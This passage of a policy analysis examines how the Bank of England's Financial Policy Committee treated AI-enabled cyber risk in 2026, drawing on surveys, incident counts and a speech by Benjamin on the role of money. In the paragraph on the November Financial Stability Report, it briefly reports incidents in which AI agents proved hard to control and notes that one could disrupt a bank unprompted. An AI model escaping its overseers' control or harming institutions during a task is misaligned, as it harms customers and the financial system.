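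The FPC met again on 25 September and was due to publish its record on the 30th. That day Ingham reported that Bailey had called for rigorous testing of frontier models and that the Bank had flagged the cyber threat (*Bailey says frontier AI risks are real and increasingly significant*, 2026). In the annual letter to the FPC in October, the Chancellor welcomed the committee's decision to include risks from AI in its refreshed medium-term priorities (HM Treasury, *Remit and recommendations for the Financial Policy Committee (FPC)*, 2026).

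In the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) of 26 November, the FPC judged that cyber and operational risks had become a more prominent threat to financial stability. It pointed to progress in AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, and in open-weight models. Open-weight models directly affect who has access to AI, an area where defenders had held the advantage in July. The FPC also noted recent incidents that showed how hard it was to control agents, alone or in groups. An AI system could therefore disrupt a bank without anyone having told it to attack.

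Firms were also worried. In a survey by the Bank and the FCA, 88% of respondents expected the cyber capabilities of frontier AI to have a moderate or high impact on their risks within two years, and 64% said patching was the area where managers' attention had increased most. These answers record expectations, and firms were likely to express concern after reading months of official warnings.

Incident reports are more direct evidence of what was happening. Firms reported more cyber incidents to the FCA in October than in any other month but one of the past five years, according to Financial News. The number was 52% higher than in May 2025, the previous peak over 18 months. The rise is consistent with a growing threat, but it does not prove that AI was the cause, because the figure does not separate AI-assisted attacks from others. Firms may also report more incidents when they are more alert.

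The NCSC, the government's technical authority on cyber security, had concluded by July that frontier AI was already changing the cost, speed and scale of cyber operations, according to the Bank of England's report that month. It still considered the basics, such as patching known flaws quickly and preparing to recover, the most effective defence in the near term. This is probably the best support for Benjamin's toolkit argument, since existing rules already call for much of this. But patching only works if a firm repairs a flaw before somebody exploits it, so a bank could have all the right procedures and still be too slow.

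### Benjamin's speech on the role of money

On 21 July, two weeks after the FPC published its assessment, Benjamin gave a speech titled *It's all about the role of money* (Benjamin, 2026). He argued that everything a central bank does should help money do three jobs: hold its value, provide a common unit for prices and debts, and allow people to pay each other. Financial stability policy, he said, should concentrate on whatever threatens those jobs or the services behind them. He applied the idea to bank capital, lending by non-banks and hedge funds, but did not discuss AI-enabled cyber attacks.

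Benjamin said that when payments are "slow, costly, or unreliable", money does not move as well as it should. A cyberattack that stops payments has the same effect, even if every bank is solvent and every deposit is safe. An attack that alters account records is a greater threat, because customers can no longer be sure how much money they have.

He also stressed that payments must be final, so that recipients know that nobody can take the money back. In a cyber attack, this finality means that a completed payment to a thief may be very hard to recover.

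Benjamin repeated his view that the financial system cannot prepare for every conceivable shock and that the central bank needs tools for the rest. His examples were again financial. He did not mention the stand-in facility that the FPC was considering in this context, but it would be the nearest operational equivalent, since it could keep some payments moving after a bank's own preparations had failed.

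### His four questions applied to frontier AI

When Benjamin introduced his rules of thumb for choosing risks in a 2025 speech, he did not apply them to cyber attacks. The answers here are an outsider's interpretation of the 2026 evidence, and neither he nor the FPC has endorsed them.

AI-enabled cyber risk is structurally systemic because banks share suppliers, software and payment systems, and it is also systemic in two of the FPC's three scenarios. The best scenario is manageable, but a cautious committee would not plan on it because it requires attackers to gain little, capabilities to spread slowly and defenders to adapt quickly, all at the same time.

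Other authorities are dealing with a large part of the problem, though probably not most of it. The PRA and the FCA supervise individual firms, the NCSC advises on defence and the AI Security Institute tests models. That leaves the FPC with failures that affect several banks at once.

The most awkward question is whether work to reduce the risk is under way. A great deal of work is, which under Benjamin's scheme could move the risk into the group that the FPC only monitors. But much of that work consists of guidance, consultations and exercises that have not happened yet. It would be more useful to ask whether the work had reduced the risk, and by December 2026 there was little evidence that it had.

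In June 2025 Benjamin placed AI among the risks that the FPC was still investigating. On the evidence since April 2026, the cyber risk from AI belongs among those on which the committee acts or supports others who are acting. The FPC had in practice begun to treat it that way when it endorsed the May statement and turned its tests towards simultaneous failures. How quickly banks can repair their systems depends partly on the companies that build the models and the volunteers who maintain much of the software, and the FPC has less influence over both.
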